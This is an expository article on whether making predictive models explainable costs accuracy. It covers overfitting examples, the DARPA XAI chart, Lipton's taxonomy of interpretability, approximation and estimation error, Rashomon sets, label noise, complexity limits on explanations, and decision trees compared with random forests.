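# Generalisation and explainability in predictive models: when the two goals conflict, and the evidence

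## What generalisation and explainability mean, and why they are thought to conflict

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether a borrower will repay a loan, or what a photograph shows. In machine learning, a program fits the model to past cases whose answers are known. Generalisation is how well the model predicts on cases not used to fit it. Explainability is how well a person can understand why the model makes its predictions.

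Many researchers believe that improving either generalisation or explainability worsens the other. Hammann and Wouters (2025) state as background that there is "generally a trade-off between accuracy and explainability". Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, observe that philosophers and computer scientists often take the trade-off for granted, but say they themselves know of no proof that it exists. There are reasonable intuitions for and against this belief, and stating them requires a few definitions.

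### Training error, test error and overfitting

The builder fits a model to past cases, called the training data. Each case has inputs, which are the recorded facts, and a label, which is the answer the model is meant to predict. Training error is the share of these cases that the fitted model gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among new cases from the same source. To estimate test error, the builder sets aside some labelled cases before fitting the model and scores it on them afterwards.

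Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, write the chance that a model h misclassifies a random new case as R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], where x is the inputs and y is the label. They use the term "generalisation error" only for the gap between R(h) and the training error. The gap is useful in proofs, but a model with a small gap can still predict badly. A coin toss, for example, is wrong half the time on both training and new cases, so its gap is zero. The dispute over explainability concerns R(h) itself, the error on new cases.

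A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in the training data, which makes its error on new cases higher than it needs to be. The risk grows with the model's complexity, which is roughly the range of patterns it can express. People measure complexity by counting adjustable numbers (parameters), rules, or the branches of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Complexity also shows in the shape of the decision boundary. If each case is a point in a space with one dimension per input, the boundary is the surface where the model's prediction changes. This surface can only be straight in a very simple model but can wind around individual points in a complex one.

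### An example in which overfitting harms both

Suppose each case has a single input, a number between 0 and 1, and the true answer is "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it. A random 20% of the labels are flipped, both in the 1,000 training cases and in later cases. Randomness in the outcome that can't be predicted from the recorded inputs is called label noise.

One possible model is the threshold rule itself. It is wrong wherever a label was flipped at random, so its error is about 20% on the training data and 20% on new cases. No model can do better on new cases, because the input contains no information about which labels will flip.

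Another model memorises the training data and gives each new case the label of the nearest training point. Its training error is 0%, since every training point is its own nearest neighbour. A new case and its nearest training point almost always have the same true answer, but each of their labels has a 20% chance of being flipped. The model errs when exactly one of the two labels is flipped, so its error on new cases is about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 32%.

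The two models' boundaries differ even more than their error rates. The threshold rule has one boundary point, at 0.5. The copying model's answer changes between any two adjacent training points with different labels. About 32% of adjacent pairs have different labels, so the copying model has about 320 boundary points. Adding a second input that doesn't affect the outcome spreads the cases over a plane. The rule's boundary then becomes a straight line, and the copying model gives the wrong answer in small regions around the flipped points on both sides of that line.

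One sentence can explain the threshold rule completely. A complete explanation of the copying model would have to list hundreds of points where its prediction switches, nearly all of which correspond to nothing real. One could still justify a single prediction by pointing to the neighbour whose label the model copied, but one in five of those labels is flipped.

Other models fall between these two and take a majority vote among several neighbours. If a model disagrees with the true rule on a share p of cases, its test error is 0.2(1 − p) + 0.8p, which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6p. The share p falls quickly as the number of neighbours that vote grows.

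| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest point | 0% | 32% |
| Majority of the nearest 3 | 16% | 26% |
| Majority of the nearest 11 | 20% | 21% |
| Threshold rule | 20% | 20% |

Someone choosing by training error alone would pick the model at the top, which predicts worst on new data and is the hardest to interpret. On this problem, any change that removes the overfitting also simplifies the decision boundary.

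### Patterns too intricate to read

This example favours the single threshold because the true rule is only one line long. Suppose instead that the true answer switches between "yes" and "no" at 50 irregularly spaced places, with the same noise and 1,000 cases. A single threshold is then little better than a coin toss, while the copying model, despite its islands, errs on only about a third of new cases. The best possible model still has an error rate of 20%, but it contains 50 separate numbers, and any shorter version is less accurate. The two goals are thought to conflict because some real patterns are intricate, and a model that captures them may be too large for anyone to read.

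Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argue that such "hidden patterns" exist, meaning complex, non-linear combinations of many inputs that carry real predictive information. Their evidence is mostly historical. For decades, researchers who worked on images and language designed features by hand. They computed quantities they expected to matter from the raw data and fed these to fairly simple models, with poor results. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of adjustable connections, did far better by learning the features from the data. Crook and colleagues suggest that this is because people recognise a face or a sentence easily but reason at a higher level than pixels or fragments of words, and cannot write down what they know in those terms. Even if someone could specify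 a few of the features, there may be too many to specify by hand.

The resulting networks are hard to follow partly because they are large. Also, unlike the questions in a decision tree, their internal quantities do not each correspond to something people have a name for. Finally, their inputs interact, so the effect of one input depends on the values of many others.

The historical argument is good evidence about images and language, but weaker evidence about a table of a few dozen well-chosen measurements, where someone has already found the meaningful features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, maintains that on such data there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones. This is consistent with the view of Crook and colleagues, who hold that some domains contain hidden patterns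 and think simple models are unlikely to be able to exploit them.

### The DARPA chart

The best-known picture of the conflict is a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The statistician Leo Breiman had stated the conflict years earlier, from his work on decision trees, but later authors reprinted DARPA's chart. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, plotted families of models with prediction accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal one. The chart puts deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees at the other, with random forests (large collections of trees that vote), support vector machines and several kinds of probabilistic model in between.

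The chart was not based on data. The slide is labelled "notional", and its axes have no units. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha again called it a notional graph, though they also wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. The chart was still marked as notional when Turek presented the programme in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. The horizontal axis, explainability, could hardly have been based on measurements in 2016, because Gunning and Aha held that explainability has to be assessed through experiments with human users, and the programme's first formal evaluations took place in late 2018.

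Gunning used the chart to show bidders that DARPA wanted to fund work on models that were easier to explain and still accurate, and so reduce the tension that the chart depicted. Later uses of the chart have obscured this purpose. Gunning's slides listed three approaches. Teams could alter deep networks so that they learned explainable features, build more structured models that were readable from the start, or infer a readable approximation from any model.

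Besides noting the missing data, Rudin objects that it is unclear which algorithms a real version of the chart should compare. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would be unfair to readable models. The chart also implies that each method is fitted once to a fixed dataset, but in practice analysts look at the results, correct the data and fit again.

Charts of this type also confuse flexibility with accuracy. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, trace the charts to a distinction in statistics between interpretability and flexibility, which later authors turned into one between interpretability and accuracy. A more flexible model is almost by definition harder to read, but whether it is also more accurate depends on the problem. In the noise example, the most flexible model was the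 least accurate.

Herm and colleagues found that nobody had validated such orderings on real data, so they tested them. They fitted five types of model to two medical datasets: a table of 13 measurements for each of 303 patients, used to detect heart disease, and a set of 3,762 brain scans, used to detect tumours. They then showed medical students a picture of how each model reached particular predictions and asked them to rate how good an explanation it was. After exclusions, they had ratings from 100 students for the heart models and 101 for the brain models.

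| Model type, from most to least accurate in the usual charts | Accuracy, heart data | Accuracy, brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 84% | 89% |
| Random forest | 78% | 66% |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 66% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 58% |
| Linear regression | 63% | 44% |

The accuracies follow the assumed order fairly well, but the gaps between them are very uneven. On the heart data, only linear regression differed reliably from the rest, so there was no reliable difference between a single tree and a deep network. On the scans, the network was far more accurate than every other model. The lower accuracies on the scans need some caution. Since 2,079 of the scans show no tumour, a model that always predicted "no tumour" would be right 55% of the time, which beats the linear regression and nearly matches the tree. Models that take each raw pixel as a separate input are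 also a poor guide to how accurate the best readable model could be.

The students' ratings fit the charts less well. They rated decision trees and random forests highest and the deep network lowest. They rated linear regression no better than support vector machines, although the charts usually put linear regression at the most explainable end. The random forests had 100 trees each, and their high score is probably partly due to the tree diagram the students saw. These ratings measure how good an explanation seems, so other experiments are needed to find out whether people can follow a model.

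### Three meanings of explainability

The horizontal axis is a problem partly because "explainable" has several meanings, and a model can rank high on one and low on another. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) set out the distinctions that most later writers use.

The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. This depends more on a model's size than on its type. A rule with three conditions passes, but a rule list with thousands does not, and Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network may be easier to work through than a very deep tree. The test can also apply either to a single prediction or to the whole model. A person can easily trace one prediction through a balanced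 tree with 1,024 endpoints, because it takes only ten yes-or-no questions, but may still be unable to take in the whole tree.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement, under which each input, parameter and calculation in the model must have its own intuitive meaning. A branch in a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so each weight might represent the strength of the link between its input and the outcome. Lipton warns that such interpretations are fragile. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

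The remaining meaning of explainability is post-hoc explanation, an account of the model produced after training. It may be a sentence of text, a list of similar past cases, a map of the parts of an image that most affect the answer, or a small readable model that imitates the large one for cases close to the one being explained. Post-hoc explanation is usually applied to black boxes, a term that Rudin points out covers both models too complicated for anyone to comprehend and models that their owners keep secret. A secret model may be quite simple, in which case publishing it would explain it better than any post-hoc method.

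Post-hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy, as Lipton notes, because it leaves the model unchanged. But the explanation may lack fidelity, which is the match between it and what the model does. Rudin argues that fidelity can never be perfect, because an explanation that reproduced the model completely would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user does not know which these are. Crook and colleagues reply that fidelity varies considerably among methods that draw on a model's internal workings. They cite Adebayo and colleagues, who tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image and found that some passed and others failed. They add that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault. This is a fair defence of particular uses, but it does not refute Rudin's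 point that an explanation can differ from the model.

Lipton's distinctions also undermine the familiar ranking of linear models as more explainable than deep networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features, such as the logarithm of the ratio between a patient's latest heart rate and the average over the past six hours. The weight on such a feature is still a single number, but it no longer means much to a doctor. The network uses the heart rates as recorded, so its inputs are easier to understand. Lipton reports that in his own work on clinical records, linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only with heavily engineered features. Linear models keep one advantage, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, in that mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution.

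Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts most of this but defends part of the ordinary view by distinguishing understanding a model from using it to understand the world. A linear model is easy to grasp as a function because the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. A small decision tree is easy to grasp because it divides the space of inputs into rectangles and gives one answer in each, so its decision boundary consists of straight edges that a person can draw. Räz agrees with Lipton that both kinds of model become harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows. Strange features don't make the function itself harder to grasp, but they make it harder to say what the function has to do with patients. Lipton's worry seems the more pressing of the two for a doctor or a judge, who has to connect the prediction with a person.

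### The strong claim and the weak claim

People who speak of the trade-off may be making the strong claim that better prediction always makes models harder to explain, or the weak claim that it does so on some problems. Both claims concern models that a person can read directly, as a whole or part by part, because a post-hoc explanation does not change the model's predictions.

Taken literally, the strong claim fails on the noise example, where replacing copying with the threshold rule improves both the predictions and the explanation. Its defenders can narrow it to models that do not overfit, and argue that any further gain in accuracy must make them harder to read. Rudin, who calls the necessary trade-off a myth, offers a case against this version as well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on any fixed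 version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the models, which exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse, with few inputs. This is one researcher's account of her own project, but the mechanism is plausible wherever the data are messy.

Crook and colleagues explicitly make the weak claim, about "some real-world tasks", but add that how accurate and readable a model can be depends on how long its builders work on it, so comparisons should hold that time fixed. With more time, the builders may improve both. Rudin's engineers had to go back to the data repeatedly, and Crook and colleagues ask what the same effort would have achieved if it had gone into explaining a black box.

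Grote and Buchholz call something a trade-off only if two aims cannot both be met and the choice between them is hard. AlphaFold, a neural-network system that predicts the shapes of proteins, meets only the first condition. No one expects a readable decision tree to do its job, but biologists who want structures to check in the laboratory have little reason to hesitate, because accurate prediction matters most for that purpose. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model may face the same conflict and find the choice much harder.

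The weak claim is also harder to refute than the strong one. A readable model that matches the best black box settles the question only for its own task. Failure to find such a model is less conclusive, since it may mean either that none exists or that nobody has looked for long enough.

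## What can be proved about the cost of restricting a model to readable forms

Researchers can answer part of this question mathematically before they look for a readable model. Dziugaite and colleagues showed how to do this without first deciding what makes a model readable. They start with the model class, the set of all models a learning method may choose from, and suppose that someone has marked some of these models as readable. Requiring a readable model then means restricting the method to the marked subset.

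Whoever marks models as readable or unreadable can use almost any standard, such as a limit on the depth of a decision tree, a ban on inner layers in a neural network, or a panel's opinion on whether an image classifier relies on sensible parts of the image. The standard can also depend on how a model is written, so the same function can count as readable in one form and unreadable in another. The main condition is that the marking must not depend on the training data. Marking models this way is a simplification, because it treats every model as either readable or not and ignores differences between readers.

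### How the restriction changes the error

Call the full class H and the readable subset G. Suppose that training picks the model with the lowest training error, and write ĥ for that model. Its error on new cases is the sum of two parts:

R(ĥ) = A(H) + [R(ĥ) − A(H)]

The first part, A(H), is the approximation error, the error the best model in H makes on new cases. No amount of data removes it. The part in brackets is the estimation error, the extra error from having limited data to find that model.

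Restricting the choice of models can never reduce the approximation error. Every model in G is also in H, so the best model in G cannot beat the best model in H, and A(G) is at least A(H). Some accounts of the trade-off consider only this error. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), for example, describes the drawback of interpretable models as a loss of expressivity, where one model is more expressive than another if it can approximate every function that the other can. That is a fair description of the approximation error, but users experience the model's total error.

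The upper bound on the estimation error moves in the opposite direction. Let g be the largest gap between training error and error on new cases for any model in H. The best model in H has a training error of at most A(H) + g. Training picks the model with the lowest training error, so the chosen model's training error is also at most A(H) + g. Its error on new cases is at most g higher, so R(ĥ) is at most A(H) + 2g, and the estimation error is at most 2g. The largest gap within G cannot exceed the largest gap within H, so the restriction lowers this bound or leaves it unchanged.

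The size of g depends on the amount of data and on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. With one input, single thresholds can label two points in every way but not three, because no single threshold produces "yes, no, yes". Models with up to 50 switching points can label 51 points in every way. Ignoring constants, g is with high probability at most about √(V/m), where V is the VC dimension and m is the number of training cases. The bound for the 50-switch models is therefore about five times the bound for single thresholds, and both halve when the amount of data quadruples.

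To see how the two parts combine, suppose the best model in the full class has an error of 10% and the best readable model has 13%.

| | Full class | Readable subset |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 10% | 13% |
| Estimation error with little data | 8% | 2% |
| Total error with little data | 18% | 15% |
| Estimation error with much data | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total error with much data | 11% | 13.2% |

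The restriction adds 3 points of approximation error regardless of the amount of data. It reduces estimation error by 6 points when there is little data, so the readable model predicts better, but by only 0.8 points when there is a lot, so the readable model predicts worse. Researchers with small and large datasets could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the trade-off, even for the same problem and the same two classes.

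The earlier examples with 20% label noise are the two extremes. When the true rule is a single threshold, restricting the class to single thresholds adds no approximation error, because the best possible model is still in the class. When the true answer switches at 50 places, the approximation error of single thresholds is close to 50%, and no reduction in estimation error could make up for that.

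The proof covers only the bound on the estimation error, and the estimation error itself can rise when the model is restricted to readable forms. Suppose H contains three models with true error rates of 0%, 30% and 40%, and only the last two are readable. With 20 training cases, the perfect model almost always has the lowest training error, so the estimation error in H is close to zero. If the two readable models make unrelated mistakes, the worse one will have the lower training error about a quarter of the time. This adds about 2.5 points of estimation error on average, on top of the 30 points that the restriction already adds.

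Dziugaite and colleagues give a general version of this exception. If the full class contains a nearly perfect model, its bound can shrink in proportion to C/m, where C measures the capacity of the class and m is the number of cases, instead of the slower √(C/m). With 10,000 cases and capacities of 100 for the full class and 25 for the readable one, the bounds are 1% for the full class and 5% for the readable one, ignoring constants. The readable class has the larger bound, despite its smaller capacity, because it does not contain a nearly perfect model.

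These results explain how a conflict can arise, but not whether one exists on a given problem. Nobody can observe A(G) or A(H) directly, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that theory alone cannot determine the right balance between simple and complex classes before learning begins. Builders therefore have to fit models from both classes and compare them on held-out cases. The proofs also assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data.

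### A readable formula that is hard to find

The analysis so far assumes that training always finds the model with the lowest training error. In practice, finding that model may take too long, and Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard example from learning theory to show that requiring the model to be readable can cause the delay.

Suppose the records contain yes-or-no facts about each patient, and the true rule is that a patient is at high risk if they have (fever and a cough) or are (over 65 and diabetic) or are (a smoker and short of breath). Most people can read this three-term formula. The same rule can also be written as a longer list of statements, all of which must be true for a patient to be at high risk. Each statement joins one fact from each bracket with "or", as in "has fever or is over 65 or smokes", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 statements. If each bracket held five facts, there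 would be 125.

The longer form is easy to learn, provided that some three-term formula fits the data perfectly. A program lists every "or" of three facts, allowing each fact to appear as itself or its opposite. With 20 facts there are 40³ = 64,000 combinations. The program deletes each statement that is false for any high-risk patient in the training data. The remaining statements include all those in the three-term formula when it is written in the longer form, so at least one of them is false for each low-risk patient. A rule that requires all of them to be true therefore classifies the training data perfectly. The work grows only as a fixed power of the number of facts.

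No comparably fast method is known for the three-term form. Dziugaite and colleagues cite proofs that no algorithm can always find an accurate three-term formula in time that grows only as a power of n, unless RP = NP, a claim about the power of randomised algorithms that most computer scientists think is false. Both forms have zero approximation error here, so requiring the readable form doesn't lower the best achievable accuracy, but it does make an accurate formula harder to find. The readable form also needs less data, since the bound on the number of training cases grows in proportion to n for the three-term formulas and to n³ for the longer ones.

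The hardness proofs concern the worst case, and many real datasets are easier. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that a method for optimising small decision trees took up to 100 times as much computing time as ordinary tree-fitting, which is much slower but often still practical. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) similarly replies to Breiman that an accurate tree may have existed even though his tree-fitting method did not find one.

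### Many models that fit equally well

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, restates the condition for a conflict: the set of readable models must not overlap with the set of all models whose training error is within a small margin of the best. Breiman had observed that the second set often contains many quite different models, which he called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crime differently.

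Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that when this set is large, it probably includes simple models. If T(f) is the training error of a model f, and θ is the chosen margin, the Rashomon set consists of every f in H for which

T(f) ≤ T(ĥ) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. If a class has a million models and 2,000 of them come within 5 points of the best training error, the ratio at that margin is 0.2%.

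Their main theorem requires that every model in the Rashomon set have a simpler model close to it, and that a small change in a model produce only a small change in its error. For yes-or-no predictions, one can measure the distance between two models as the share of training cases on which they disagree. The second condition then always holds for training error, because two models that disagree on 2% of cases can differ in error by at most 2 points. Suppose the best model errs on 20% of training cases and the margin is 5 points, so the set includes models that err on up to 25%. A complex model that errs on 22% is in the set. If a simple model disagrees with it on at most 2% of cases, the simple model errs on at most 24% and is also in the set.

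The size of the Rashomon set determines how many simple models the theorem guarantees. A ball around a complex model contains every model within a fixed distance of it. If ten such balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, and each includes a simple model, the set contains at least ten simple models.

The proof relies mainly on the condition that every good model has a simple neighbour. The best model in H is itself in the Rashomon set, so the condition guarantees a simple model that is nearly as good, even if the set is small. A larger set guarantees more such models.

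The size of the set of nearly-best models would matter more if simple models were scattered at random through the class. Semenova and colleagues work this out for a class of 100,000 models. If 5% of the models are nearly the best, 104 simple models give at least a 99% chance that one or more of them is in that 5%. If only 0.1% are nearly the best, it takes 5,156. They call this case artificial, and their measurements suggest that it is far from what happens in practice. Among decision trees up to seven questions deep, the shares of nearly-best models they describe as large are about 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%. Random scattering would almost never put a simple model into so small a fraction of the class, so if simple models are there, it must be because they approximate the complex ones well.

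The researchers estimated the ratio for trees of increasing depth on 38 classification datasets from a public repository, using a margin of 5 points. They did the same for polynomials of increasing degree on 14 datasets with numerical outcomes. All 52 datasets showed all or part of the same curve. As the class grew, the lowest training error fell at first while the ratio stayed level or rose. Then the error levelled off and the ratio dropped steeply, because the class was gaining poor models much faster than good ones. The bend in the curve marks the smallest class that fits the training data well. Models from that class predicted new cases about as well as models from larger classes, and sometimes better.

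This curve compares small trees with larger trees, and low-degree polynomials with higher-degree ones, so it does not test readable models against black boxes. In a separate experiment that comes closer to such a test, Semenova and colleagues fitted five methods, including logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes), single trees and random forests, to the 38 classification datasets. The five methods came within about 5 points of one another wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, but differed widely on only some of the datasets where it was small. The researchers therefore suggest that if several very different methods perform equally well, which is easy to check, searching for a simpler model is probably worth the effort.

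How much we can learn from these findings about the trade-off depends on the margin. In the invented example above, the best readable model was 3 points worse than the best model overall, so with a margin of 5 points, the two would count as equally good. That may be reasonable for recommending films, but a 3-point difference could matter a great deal to a hospital.

### From label noise to simpler models

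Semenova, Rudin and Parr left open why so many datasets have many good models. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose label noise as one cause. Their argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

Semenova and colleagues first prove that the variance of a model's score rises whenever labels flip at random. Suppose a model errs on 10% of clean labels, and then a random 20% of the labels flip. The model now errs on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases. Its score on any one case is either right or wrong, so the variance of that score is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. The variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. They prove similar results for noise that varies with the inputs or concentrates near the decision boundary.

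The second step is that higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to a model's error on new cases. The proof gives an upper bound on the gap between the two for models that are close to the best. With 1,000 training cases, a million such models and 95% confidence, the bound rises from 6.6 to 9.2 points as the largest variance among the models rises from 0.09 to 0.19. A higher bound allows a larger gap but does not prove that one occurs.

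In the third step, an analyst notices the gap and switches to a simpler class of models. Analysts usually notice it through cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data and tests the model on it. This step is an observation about practice. As the researchers added more noise to four real datasets, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened for decision trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower trees.

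The fourth step is that the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. Semenova and colleagues found that the ratio fell as the class became more complex, for trees and linear models on 19 datasets. They also proved this for full decision trees, in which every branch has the same length, under two main assumptions. One is that the data include enough uninformative inputs that no good tree can rely on them alone. The other is that, at every endpoint of every good tree, the correctly classified training cases outnumber the incorrect ones by at least the margin θ times the size of the dataset.

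The researchers say that both assumptions usually hold in practice, but the second is quite restrictive. With 1,000 cases and a margin of 5 points, every endpoint needs at least 50 cases, so a tree can have at most 20 endpoints. A full tree five questions deep has 32, so at that margin the proof covers full trees only up to four questions deep, although the calculations on real datasets went up to seven.

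The last step in the path applies the 2019 argument again. If a large share of the models in the simpler class are good, an even simpler model may be good too. This step still requires simple models that closely approximate the good ones.

Noise also affects the size of the Rashomon set more directly. If each label flips with probability ρ, any difference between two models' error rates shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. Two models that are 5 points apart on clean labels are only 3 points apart when 20% of the labels flip. With a fixed margin, more models then count as nearly the best, even if the model class stays the same. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to 12 datasets and listed all the good trees up to four questions deep, the number of good trees rose with the noise on average. Noise can therefore reduce the accuracy lost by using a readable model, as well as make that loss harder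 to detect.

Semenova and colleagues give a complete proof of the connection between noise and the Rashomon ratio for ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. Adding random noise to the inputs has the same effect as a stronger penalty. It shrinks the range of weights under consideration, and the ratio then rises. However, this proof covers noise in the inputs, whereas the rest of the argument concerns noise in the labels. They acknowledge that the evidence for the general connection comes more from experiments than from tight mathematical bounds.

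In the approximation and estimation analysis, noise raises the estimation error of a complex class by increasing the risk of overfitting, much as a shortage of data does. Enough data can overcome this. If the best complex model captures a real pattern that no readable model can express, the complex model will eventually predict better, although noise will reduce its advantage.

### Where the argument fails or weakens

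A large Rashomon set need not contain a readable model, even when the labels are noisy. In the example where the true answer switches at 50 irregular places and 20% of the labels are random, moving each switching point slightly changes the answer for very few cases. Infinitely many models therefore predict almost as well as the best one, but they all have many switching points, so none of them is a short rule.

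Counting models can also make a set look larger than it is. Semenova and colleagues give the example of a linear model that includes a person's age in both years and days. Many different weightings of the two give the same predictions, so a single function is counted as many models. They therefore also count distinct patterns of predictions.

Rudin writes that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" the conflict between accuracy and simplicity, but only if two conditions hold. There must be enough noise to produce many good models, and the simpler class of models must represent the complex one well enough. The 50-switch example meets the first condition but not the second.

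She also distinguishes noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, from noise-free ones, in which the inputs determine the outcome. Predicting whether someone will commit a crime in the next two years is noisy because the answer depends on events that no record contains yet. Recognising a chair in a photograph is noise-free because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin concedes that noise-free problems may not have the Rashomon effect to the same extent, and observes that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

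The distinction plausibly explains why researchers in different fields disagree about the trade-off. On noise-free problems, a complex model can keep improving until it is almost perfect, and there is no random error to mask a simpler model's shortcomings. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that it is easy to construct a tiny Rashomon set by generating labels from a complicated function without noise.

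Noise is still an imperfect guide. Rudin and colleagues point to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its labels have little noise, yet almost any method does well on it because the classes are far enough apart for many different boundaries to separate them. Noise also depends on what is recorded. An outcome that looks random given ten measurements may be much easier to predict with an eleventh, and better record-keeping can make a dataset less noisy.

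### What a simpler explanation must get wrong

The results so far concern replacing a complex model with a readable one. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) instead considers keeping the complex model and explaining it with a simpler one. It measures the complexity of a function f by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest computer program that calculates f. Its complexity gap theorem states that if an explanation g has complexity less than K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g and f give different answers for at least one input.

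The proof is by contradiction. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. The shortest program for f would then be no longer than the one for g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. The theorem holds for every model and every method of explanation because it follows almost directly from the definition of complexity.

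The theorem limits a readable model's fidelity to the original model, but not its accuracy on new cases. For example, a single threshold at 0.5 differs from the earlier model that copied its nearest training point on about 20% of cases, so it explains that model poorly. But it predicts new cases better, because the complexity it leaves out was overfitting.

The theorem also does not establish how often the explanation is wrong, because the input on which the two functions differ may never occur. For example, a risk model might behave in a complicated way for patients with a negative age, and a much simpler explanation could match it for every real patient. Rao distinguishes the worst-case error, taken over all possible inputs, from the expected error on inputs that occur. The theorem guarantees only that the worst-case error is above zero. Rao also states that the expected error must be above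 zero for any explanation simpler than the model, but the negative-age example is a counterexample.

For some functions, the disagreement must be large. Rao considers functions that assign a random yes or no to every combination of n yes-or-no inputs. A full description of such a function generally has to list all 2ⁿ answers. A short explanation will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the combinations, because there are far too few short programs to cover all the possible functions. Rao states this for explanations of nearly the full length, which cannot be right, because a program that long could list almost all the answers and be wrong on very few. His counting argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the full length when n is large. Models trained on real data are not random functions, so this is an extreme case.

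Rudin and colleagues explain why the two tasks differ in difficulty. When someone approximates a model already in use, the model's outputs replace the labels, and those outputs contain no noise. The explanation therefore has to reproduce every irregularity in the model, even those that came from accidents of the training data. A readable model fitted to the original labels can leave out irregularities that do not help to predict new cases.

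Rao concludes from his results that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. "Error" here means the mismatch between an explanation and the model it explains. A regulator who required a readable model would avoid this mismatch, and might lose little accuracy on a noisy problem. Explaining a model after training need not restrict the choice of model, but Fazelpour points out that some demands restrict it indirectly. For example, a hospital that insists on reliable estimates of how uncertain each prediction is may end up choosing a linear model, because the theory behind such estimates is better established for linear models than for deep networks.

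## Single decision trees against forests of trees

The best-known statement of the conflict, in Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), compares single decision trees with random forests, which combine many trees. The paper gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods".

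Leo Breiman had helped to develop both decision trees and random forests, and had seen how well people could read a single tree. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal trials in Colorado and showed the state's judges a large tree that predicted how long each case would take. One split in the tree separated out a district with longer delays. Breiman didn't comment on it, but as he left he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet.

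### How a program grows a tree

A program grows a decision tree from the top down, starting with all the training cases in one group. It tries every question of the form "is this input at most this value?" and keeps the one that best separates cases with different answers. It then splits each of the two resulting groups in the same way, until a group contains only one answer or the tree reaches a size limit. Each final group, called a leaf, predicts its most common answer. CART, which Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984, works this way. Computer scientists call this method greedy because it picks the best question at each step without checking how that choice affects later ones.

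Counting errors is a poor way to choose a tree's questions one at a time. Suppose a group has 80 healthy and 20 sick patients, and a question separates 50 of the healthy patients from everyone else. The tree still predicts "healthy" for both new groups, so there are still 20 errors, even though half the patients are now in a group with no sick patients. CART therefore usually minimises Gini impurity, which is 2np(1 − p) for a group of n cases in which a share p have one of the two answers. Here the question reduces the total from 32 to 24.

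Gini impurity does not help a greedy program choose a split when two inputs matter only in combination. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two switches is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either switch leaves both groups half "yes" and half "no". Neither split reduces impurity, so the program may split on an irrelevant input instead.

### Why many trees predict better than one

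Trees grown this way are unstable. Breiman found that removing a random 2% or 3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. A random forest uses this instability to grow many different trees. For each tree, the program draws a new sample of the training cases, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. At each split it considers only a few randomly chosen inputs. The forest then predicts whatever most of its trees predict.

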